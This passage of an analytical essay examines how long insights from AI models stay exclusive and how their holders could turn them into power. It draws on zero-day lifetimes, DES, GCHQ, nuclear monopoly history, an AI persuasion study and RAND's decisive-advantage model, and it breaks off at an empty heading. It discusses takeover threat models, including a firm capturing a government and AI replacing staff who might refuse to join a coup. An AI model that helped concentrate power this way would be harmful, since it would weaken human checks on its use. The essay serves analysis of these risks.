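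The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average between their private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter were disclosed within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). These figures fit a constant rate of disclosure fairly well. At a constant rate with a mean of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws would be disclosed within 2 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.6.

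Someone who knew of a software flaw could hardly have predicted how long it would last. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws didn't get fixed any faster than minor ones, and that flaws in widely available programs didn't get fixed any sooner than others. If the same holds for insights from models, a developer could plan around the average time an insight stays exclusive, but would be unwise to count on any particular one lasting that long.

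The study also measured how often others independently discover and disclose the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's slides on the research, calls the share found this way in a given period the collision rate. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a stockpile after a year. If rediscovery at that rate were the only way to lose a flaw, it would stay private for about 17 years on average. The actual lifetimes were shorter, presumably in part because software upgrades made some flaws useless before any outsider found them. A secret can therefore lose its value while its holder is still the only one who knows it, which is a particular danger for strategic knowledge about an opponent who keeps changing.

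With r = 0.06 in the simple model, 100 readers and s = 0.5 give a mean window of 21 months, and leaks account for nearly nine tenths of the risk. With 10 readers, the mean window is about nine years. A holder whose rivals are slow therefore has good reason to keep its circle small. In the first example, the same cut from 100 readers to 10 added only about three and a half months.

The low figure may not be reliable even for software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the researchers could observe only the flaws that became public. A foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw would also keep it secret, so the window would close without leaving a trace in the data. Brown, whose firm Exodus supplies such flaws to customers, also disagreed with the estimate. He told Motherboard that in his experience the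 average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. That would imply a closing rate of about 1 a year, similar to the one in the first example.

The data also predate AI systems that can search code for flaws. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, software defenders have used one such system before its general release, so lifetimes have presumably fallen. AI probably speeds up rediscovery in other fields too. Human researchers bring different habits and hunches to a problem, but developers who put the same question to similar models may get similar answers at about the same time. This would affect capability knowledge most, because every frontier developer is looking for ways to build better AI. An unexpected finding in a little-studied area of biology might stay private for much longer.

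### A codebreaking method that stayed private for fourteen years

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's researchers developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasoning behind its design. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, later explained why. By 1974, he and his colleagues at IBM knew of an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that did not appear in the open literature.

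The attack starts with two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. DES mixes each with parts of a secret key k using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow either message through the cipher. But the key cancels out of the difference between them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

DES then passes the bits through eight lookup tables, and repeats the process for 16 rounds. Some differences between two inputs to a table lead to particular differences between the outputs more often than chance would. An attacker who can get the target machine to encrypt enough pairs of messages can look for pairs that followed a likely trail of differences, and use them to deduce the key.

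IBM designed the tables in DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. For each table and each nonzero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference, so each table on a trail multiplied the trail's probability by at most about a quarter. The wiring between rounds forced every trail through many tables. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who later discovered the attack independently, estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, or more than 10¹⁵ bytes, which Coppersmith calls infeasible.

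Biham and Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. IBM and the NSA had known it since about 1974, so they had about 14 years before independent researchers began to work it out and 16 before anyone could read about it. Another government's codebreakers may also have had it and said nothing.

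The secret knowledge helped DES, a widely used American cipher, withstand an attack that outsiders hadn't anticipated. Secrecy also let the United States keep to itself a method that works against many other ciphers. IBM stayed silent after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the method and weakened the country's advantage over others in cryptography. Coppersmith doesn't say what, if anything, the NSA broke with the method, so the value of keeping it secret is unknown. He helped to design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but Biham and Shamir's results support his claim that the design resists the attack.

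The secret survived even though anybody could study the cipher it had shaped. Researchers recovered several of the design criteria by working backwards from the published tables. Others noticed IBM's silence and suspected that it hid a deliberate weakness, so the secrecy lost some people's trust. The method itself must have stayed secret so long partly because few people were able to look for it. The cryptographer Schneier notes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse DES when IBM submitted it. A developer with a discovery about AI today has far more qualified competitors.

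### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, held an arguably greater discovery for a shorter time and got much less out of it. Two people had always needed to share a secret key before they could communicate securely, and armed forces struggled to manage the vast number of keys this required. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, read a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting a phone call by having the recipient add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper can't remove the noise. As Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, everyone had assumed that secure communication without a shared secret was impossible, so there was "no incentive to look". Ellis realized from the report that it was possible if the recipient took part in the encryption.

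Ellis proved in January 1970 that the idea could work in principle, but couldn't find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The recipient multiplies two large primes, P and Q, and sends out the product N. Anyone can then encrypt a message M by raising it to the power N and keeping the remainder after dividing by N. Decrypting it requires P and Q, which an eavesdropper could find only by factorising N. In January 1974, another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a second scheme, and later devised a simpler way for two people to agree on a key in public.

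Outsiders caught up within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976, almost six and a half years after Ellis's report. In April 1977, three researchers at MIT described the RSA algorithm, which is essentially Cocks's method, about three years and five months after his note. GCHQ kept its own work secret until December 1997, about two decades after the knowledge had stopped being exclusive. Singh reports that GCHQ was about to go public in 1987, but a retired intelligence officer's embarrassing memoirs made the government more cautious.

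These windows are much longer than the 8 months in the first example, but we can't infer from two famous successes how long a typical secret lasts. We know about such cases because the holders eventually told their stories. Secrets that leaked within weeks are less likely to become famous, and we don't know about those that nobody has rediscovered or admitted to.

GCHQ appears to have done little with public-key encryption during the years it had the idea to itself. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) argues that the agency discovered the mathematics without understanding its significance. Schneier says GCHQ missed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and he thinks it didn't even see a solution to the problem of distributing keys. The criticism about key distribution looks unfair, because Ellis begins his history with that problem, and Robert Hannigan,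 then GCHQ's director, said the cost of distributing keys had prompted the work. The criticism about signatures is harder to dismiss, since nothing in Ellis's account corresponds to them. Ellis also concedes that his closed community didn't anticipate one major class of public-key schemes that academics later published, though that class proved weak. Keeping a secret within a small group protects it but also limits how many people can notice its uses.

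Hannigan's *Front doors and strong locks* (2016) gives a more practical reason for the slow start: computer processing was too expensive at the time. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, didn't appear until the 1980s. By then, anyone could read about the method in the academic literature.

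## What the holder needs to turn knowledge into power

GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself for several years but lacked computers cheap enough to use it. Knowing something first creates an opportunity, but taking it usually requires complementary assets, such as factories, laboratories, money, staff or legal authority.

### Who profits from an invention

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece, explains why inventors so often lose out to imitators. Its first example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. But the scanner was so sophisticated that hospitals needed training and servicing to run it, and EMI could provide neither. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical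 equipment, and they could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its essential features. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and who owns the assets needed to exploit it. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build or hire the assets it lacks, but if copying is easy, most of the profit goes to whoever controls the scarce ones, such as a network of trained service engineers. IBM's 1981 personal computer was the opposite case from the scanner. Its components were mostly standard, but IBM's name attracted retailers and software writers, and the company had shipped more than 500,000 machines by the end of 1984.

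A developer with private knowledge relies on secrecy, whereas EMI relied on patents, and the developer may lose that secrecy by using the knowledge. Teece points out that an inventor can buy up scarce assets before announcing the invention, while the owners don't yet know what those assets will be worth. This takes money and time, and 8 months of exclusive knowledge would be long enough to sign contracts but too short to build most factories.

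### Four insights compared

If a developer learns from its model that blocking a certain protein would halt a disease, somebody still has to make a drug that acts on the protein and show that the drug is safe and works. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, used its software to identify a protein called TNIK as a drug target for a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from target to a candidate drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. That timeline is the industry's own figure, according to another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could exhale an average of 98.4 mL more air than before. The result is encouraging, but the drug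 is still experimental.

Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, and only about 10% of the candidates that enter human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) put the median cost of a new drug at $708 million and the mean at $1.31 billion, based on 38 drugs approved in 2019. Most of this pays for failures, and the median falls to $193 million without the adjustment for abandoned drugs. A developer that knew in advance which targets would work could therefore save perhaps 70% of the cost, but regulators would still require it to run the trials. Mulcahy and colleagues also found that 20 firms accounted for 81% of clinical trial activity in 2019, at a lower cost per patient than the rest,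 so an AI developer would probably have to share its profits with one of them.

The holder of a new material needs a plant to make it, but can remain the only supplier after it goes on sale. Teece gives the example of petrochemical catalysts, whose structure a customer can analyse without being able to work out how they were made, so the customer has to keep buying from the supplier.

A holder can turn some mathematical results into power without acquiring new assets, if it already owns the right ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Engineers can read and apply the rule without running AlphaEvolve, so it counts as extracted insight. The rule frees up 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average, and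 Google had used it for over a year before announcing it. The same percentage saving would free up the equivalent of 7,000 machines for a holder with a million, but less than one machine for a holder with 100. Many other results have no obvious use. AlphaEvolve also showed that 593 spheres can touch a central one of the same size in 11 dimensions, but keeping that record secret would give the holder little advantage.

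To use an undisclosed software flaw, its holder needs people who can exploit it, a target worth entering and protection from the consequences, but not a factory. An intelligence agency may have legal authority to enter a foreign network, but a company that did the same would usually be committing a crime. The company could sell the flaw to a government, but it would then no longer be the only one that knew about it.

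| Insight | Delay before it pays | Main cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug target | 10 to 15 years | $708 million for the median drug, including failures | Clinical trials, usually in public registries |
| New material | Probably years | A plant, or a deal with somebody who owns one | The product, though perhaps not how to make it |
| Mathematical result | Perhaps weeks, if software can apply it | Little, if the holder already has the computers | Possibly nothing |
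| Undisclosed software flaw | Perhaps days to months | Skilled staff and legal cover | Nothing until somebody uses it, and then perhaps the intrusion |

The delays are rough judgements, except for the drugs figure. Insights that benefit the holder quickly and quietly tend to improve something the holder already owns. Exclusive knowledge would therefore add most to the power of parties that are already powerful. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar conclusion about the AI industry in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expect a few firms to dominate the market through tight control of complementary assets, even though models are improving rapidly.

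Governments have an extra advantage because they can deny others the use of assets on their territory. Teece notes that a country can block a foreign inventor from owning factories or selling products there, which may force the inventor to license the technology to local firms. A company with a secret cure would need each country's permission to sell it there.

### Making money by trading

A holder can avoid most of these obstacles by profiting from foreknowledge, which means knowing early what everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished this from discovery, which means finding something that would stay unknown unless someone looked for it, such as the properties of an alloy. Hirshleifer showed that foreknowledge can make its holder rich even if the holder produces nothing.

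In Hirshleifer's example, 1,000 identical farmers each have 100 units of corn today and will harvest 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims, which are promises to deliver one unit next year in one kind of weather only. A good-weather claim trades for 0.3 units of today's corn. A bad-weather claim trades for 0.5, even though bad weather is less likely, because corn would then be scarce.

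One farmer learns that the weather will be good. Her bad-weather corn will never exist, but nobody else knows that, so she sells claims to all 80 units and buys good-weather claims with the proceeds:

80 × 0.5 = 40 units of today's corn

40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133 good-weather claims.

Next year she has 333 units instead of 200. The total harvest is still 200,000 units, so the other farmers have 133 fewer between them. If all 1,000 farmers had learned the forecast before trading, good-weather claims would have risen to 0.5, bad-weather claims would have become worthless, and everyone would have ended up with their own harvest. The community as a whole would have had no reason to pay for the forecast unless farmers could still have changed what they planted.

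The farmer can do better still by betting everything. Her corn and claims are worth 200 units, enough to buy 667 good-weather claims. If she then announces the forecast and people believe her, the price rises to 0.5 and her claims are worth 333 units. She therefore gains from ending the secrecy, and she needs exclusive knowledge only until she finishes buying.

Discoveries also create chances to trade, besides whatever they add to output. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, in 1794 and spent years trying to stop people from copying it, mostly without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have speculated on cotton or the land that grew it, since he knew about the machine before anyone else. Similarly, a developer that discovered how to make good batteries without lithium could bet against lithium producers before telling anyone.

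To trade on its knowledge, the holder needs only money and a few trusted people, because the market supplies the rest. The other traders don't have to understand or approve of what the holder knows. A frontier developer or a government would start with far more money than Whitney had.

Trading can pay for complementary assets, but a trader can't win more than other people are willing to stake. Hirshleifer also mentions that a trader may have little money to bet, that the right market may not exist, and that unrelated events may move prices. Whitney, for example, couldn't be sure that cotton would get cheaper, because many other things affected its price. The corn example also assumes that the farmer is too small to affect prices. Her winning bet raised her wealth by two thirds, and ten in a row would multiply it by about 165. Long before that, her purchases would drive up the prices she paid,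 and her neighbours would learn to stop trading with her.

### Strategic knowledge and persuasion

Like foreknowledge, strategic knowledge often changes who gets what without adding to the total. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 million for a company whose owner would accept $60 million. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $80 million. A buyer who has learned the owner's limit can offer $62 million instead and gain $18 million at the owner's expense. But the buyer still needs the $62 million, and an owner who finds the offer insulting can refuse it.

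Forecasts of a rival's behaviour likewise help only a party that can act on them, such as a firm with a product to launch or a state with an army to position. It is unclear how much a frontier model could add to a good human negotiator or analyst, though there is better evidence about persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI can persuade people better than human experts can. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and released the study in June 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation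 lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were commercial models from four companies.

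| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
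| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to an AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and few voters would give a campaign 14 minutes of their attention. So although the study is strong evidence that AI can persuade people in a text conversation,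 it is much weaker evidence that AI could win an election.

### What people keep when the model stops running

The coaching comes close to testing what people could learn from a persuasive model and then use without it. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

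Hackenburg and colleagues also held the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims can't explain everything, though. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI.

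On this evidence, a party that studied these models and then switched them off would keep little of the models' advantage. But people might learn more from a more capable model. The AI in the experiments followed a strategy that earlier research had described, so there was no secret technique for the debaters to learn. In chess, some of AlphaZero's advantage came from unfamiliar ideas, and champions improved after a few examples. The debaters also had only eight hours to learn. And because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, the debaters had to write every reply during the conversation. A real campaign could have a model write thousands of arguments in advance for its staff to paste in, which would preserve some of the model's speed without letting it talk to anyone.

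A running model supplies labour as well as knowledge. If a campaign wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 30 million voters, it would need 7 million hours of work, or about 4,400 people working full-time for a year. With a running model, it would mainly need computers and a way to reach the voters. Lessons from studying the model might make each of the 4,400 people slightly more persuasive, but the campaign would still have to recruit, pay and manage them.

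It would also have to keep them willing to cooperate. Any of the 4,400 could refuse to use a dishonest script, resign or talk to a journalist. Because people have to act on extracted insight for it to have any effect, they have some control over how the holder uses it. That control weakens as a running model takes over the work, which matters most for plans that many people would refuse to join, such as a coup. Even when people do all the work, this safeguard is imperfect, because most employees will carry out lawful and profitable instructions, and those who see only a small part of a plan may not know what they are helping with.

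### When one insight might be enough

Labour would matter much less if a single insight were valuable enough. An agency that already intercepted messages might need only a small staff to exploit a general way to break a widely used form of encryption. A developer with enough computers could use a much cheaper way to train AI to build a better model.

An insight can also be worth far more to a trader than to society. Hirshleifer notes that a minor change in locomotive design might lead planners to choose a different route for a railway, drastically changing the price of land. Someone who knew of the change first could make a fortune by trading land, even though the invention did little for anyone else.

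History shows that a single idea can be enormously valuable, but not that its first holder usually captures the value. Cotton production soared after Whitney invented the cotton gin, but he struggled to collect from its users, and General Electric ended up owning EMI's CT scanner business. Whitney and EMI both had to sell something that others could copy. An agency that could apply its discovery in secret might do better, and outsiders would be less likely to hear of its success.

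The known insights from AI so far are more modest. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, but this shortened the whole training by only 1%, because most of the work was in other parts. Halving the training time would take 69 separate improvements of 1%. Somebody would have to find, test and install each one, though an AI system can save much of that effort. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such calculations from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

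## When a knowledge lead grows and when it fades

A party that has turned private knowledge into money or a better model is ahead of its rivals, at least for now. The lead will grow only if being ahead helps the leader more than copying helps its rivals. Writers on AI have argued about this since Bostrom's book. They mostly had fast-improving AI systems in mind, but much of the argument also applies to private study.

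### The dispute over decisive advantage

Bostrom compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far ahead the leading project is. If the change takes weeks and the next project is months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else has started, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the change takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months won't give the leader much advantage.

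The leader would also have to grow a great deal. Readers of Grace's summary discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output. It would produce $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current world output. He agreed that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% if what it held, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became the kind of resource that mattered. He saw little reason to think AI exceptional without a rapid change.

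People who doubt that any project could get so far ahead usually argue that others would imitate it and its lead would fade. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, which is consistent with this view.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restated the argument, withdrew a key step and explained the mistake. He had supposed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a 30-year technological lead would plausibly have been enough to take over the world. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common today. In his view, nobody managed it in the nineteenth century because spies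 had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas a company would have to keep its ideas secret for only a few months or years.

The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a developer has 300 ideas that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the developer is three years ahead. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the developer a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

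Kokotajlo compares two projects that use only their own ideas to identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Most projects, however, take many of their ideas from public research. If the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries in-house, it is as if a strong wind provided most of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply. He reckons that keeping a three-year lead under these conditions would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

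Similarly, an acceleration that everybody shares adds relatively few private insights to the leader's stock. In the earlier example, 100 readers found 100 insights a year, each of which stayed exclusive for 8 months on average, so the developer held 67 at a time. Suppose AI makes researchers everywhere ten times as fast, while staff leak at the same rate. The developer now finds 1,000 insights a year, but rivals rediscover them ten times as fast, so each stays exclusive for only about five weeks and the developer holds 95 at a time. If only the developer speeds up, it holds 667.

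Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is possible. He expects that a single corporation would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He thinks the company would be more likely to gain control of the United States government from inside, through lobbying and activism improved by technology, than to fight a war against the country. Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and doubts this only for smaller bodies such as companies. The two therefore disagree less than it first seemed, and mostly about companies.

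### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon yet built.

The United States first used the bomb within a month, against Japan, which surrendered days after the second bombing. Historians still argue about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed to the surrender. Afterwards, the monopoly probably made the United States and its allies somewhat safer. The United States could bring most of its soldiers home while a large Soviet army stayed in Europe, and the threat of atomic attack may have discouraged Stalin from pushing further west.

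The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States much less control over what the Soviet Union did. Communist governments took power across Eastern Europe. In June 1948, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in supplies and moving B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the supply planes, but they kept up the blockade for almost eleven months. The Soviet Union also never agreed to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

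One reason was that the Americans couldn't do enough damage, because they had only a few bombs in the first year and needed aircraft to deliver them. A reader of Grace's summary pointed out that there were no intercontinental missiles, and that the Soviet Union had a pretty good air force and air defences. Another thought the United States would probably have declined to attack if the chances of ruling the world and of being destroyed were even. Many Americans would also have refused to support a surprise attack on a country that had been their ally until 1945.

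The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended after four years, partly because much of the knowledge behind it had already spread. After Hiroshima, physicists knew that a bomb would work. The American government published a general account of the project the same month, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed details of the design to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. The Soviet Union still needed years to obtain uranium and build reactors, so the American lead in these complementary assets lasted longer than the exclusive knowledge.

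Having the atomic bomb also did little to speed up the next invention. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955, a gap of three years compared with four for the atomic bomb.

This single case supports the people who expect imitators to catch up, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, whose argument would require a lead of about 30 years at the pace of progress since the Industrial Revolution. Another reader of Grace's summary offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Others replied that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success, and that large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies too. If so, a leader facing divided opponents may need a smaller technological lead than their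 size suggests.

Unlike the United States in 1945, a developer with private knowledge from a model could keep secret even the fact that it had learned something. Some of that knowledge might also help it learn more, which knowledge of the bomb hardly did.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models when a head start fades and when it becomes permanent. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could use them to coerce anyone.

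The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. During a head start of 3 to 24 months, the leader has advantages in technology, deployment and hardware that come from outside the model. Once these have faded, the gap in technology, x, changes according to

change in x per year = λx + βz.

Here x is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, so they are equal at x = 0 and the leader's is about twice as good at x = 0.7. The deployment gap, z, is a similar measure of how much AI labour each has put to work, and β is how much the leader learns from deploying more. λ covers all other changes in the technology gap. A negative λ means the follower catches up by imitation, while a positive λ means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap widens even if neither side deploys anything.

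A lead can also grow when λ is negative. If there is enough hardware, the deployment gap changes according to

change in z per year = ρx − δz,

where ρ is how strongly better technology encourages deployment and δ is how fast a deployment gap closes by itself. The deployment gap stops changing when ρx = δz, or z = ρx/δ. At that point, learning from deployment adds βρx/δ a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes |λ|x. The lead therefore grows if

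βρ > |λ|δ.

A knowledge lead grows under the flywheel condition, when deployment improves the technology and better technology leads to more deployment, faster than imitation and saturation can close the gaps in both.

A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases has λ = −0.15, δ = 0.15, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4. The left side of the condition is then 0.08 and the right side 0.0225, so the lead should grow quickly. But Sytsma assumes that an economy learns only from AI it can run, and in this case the leader doesn't have enough computers. Its lead then depends on how much of its extra income it invests in hardware. In the example, it invests slightly too little to sustain the lead, though in the long run imitation would take about 30 years to halve it. If the leader invests more, the shortage of hardware protects its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford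 to keep up.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In about 20% of runs, the two economies converged. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The rest met the conditions for divergence but had barely diverged by then, with the leader about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly affected the share of runs that converged. λ was positive in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Hardware investment drove the gap in another 80, and the flywheel alone drove it in the remaining 2.

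These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ. Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, and negative in the other 1,500. On those numbers, about 78% of the runs with a positive λ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative λ. The result therefore depends heavily on the sign of λ, which the simulations can't determine. Someone who thought a positive λ had only a 10% chance could reweight the runs and would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of half.

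The upper limit of 0.50 is especially speculative. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software now improves fast enough to double effective computing power every six months, and assumed that automating research would make this four times as fast. For simplicity, Sytsma also assumed that half of the improvement would matter for general technology and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed. The result, about 0.5 a year, seems to be the rate at which x would widen, but λ is multiplied by x. The two agree only when x = 1, so for smaller leads a λ of 0.50 would give slower growth than the calculation implies.

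The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can and that the leader can deploy it reliably. It keeps λ constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, some gaps would become very large but eventually stop growing. The model mostly leaves out alliances and political responses.

### A leader that only studies its model

Sytsma doesn't discuss developers that don't deploy their models, so applying the equation to them is an inference, not a RAND finding. A leader that only studies its model has a technological lead, x, but chooses not to deploy the model. If its rival also deploys nothing, z stays at 0 and only λ determines how x changes. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good, so x = 0.7. Then x halves in 5 years if λ = −0.14 and doubles in 7 years if λ = 0.10.

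Now suppose the rival deploys widely, so that z = −1. On Sytsma's scale, this means AI has multiplied the rival's labour by about 2.7, counting people and machines together, while the leader's workforce has had no help. The rival learns from all this use. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.10, the gap changes at the rate

0.10x − 0.1,

which is negative unless x is greater than 1. The leader's technology would have to be more than 2.7 times as good as the rival's before its lead grew at all. At x = 0.7, the lead shrinks slowly at first and disappears in about 12 years, even though λ is positive. With λ = −0.14, it disappears in just under 5 years.

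| λ | Rival's deployment | Leader's technology relative to the rival's, at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | None | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| −0.14 | Wide (z = −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | None | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | Wide (z = −1) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The outcome depends heavily on β, but there is almost no evidence about its value. Sytsma drew it from the whole range between 0 and 1 because nothing like it has existed before. At β = 0.5, a lead would grow only if x exceeded 5, which means technology about 150 times as good as the rival's. At β = 0.01, almost any lead would grow.

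A study-only leader could partly make up for what it misses by deploying older models and keeping only the newest for study. It could also learn from what its rivals' customers say and publish about their experience, though its rivals would learn from that too. The theoretical model describes whole economies, so it fits a government that keeps one AI model secret better than it fits a single company.

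The leader also gives up the income from deployment and the hardware that income would buy. A government can pay for computers with taxes, and a company may have investors or profits from trading on what it knows. A company with neither would find it hard to train the next model, however much it had learned from the last one.

Keeping a model undeployed may help the leader, because rivals wouldn't see the usual signs that they were falling behind. Sytsma tested a follower that acted once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's access to computing and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases with a negative λ, but in only 6.2% of cases with a positive λ. Acting earlier worked better. A leader that only studied its model might not open such an income gap, so rivals who watched incomes would respond late or not at all.

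### What could make λ positive

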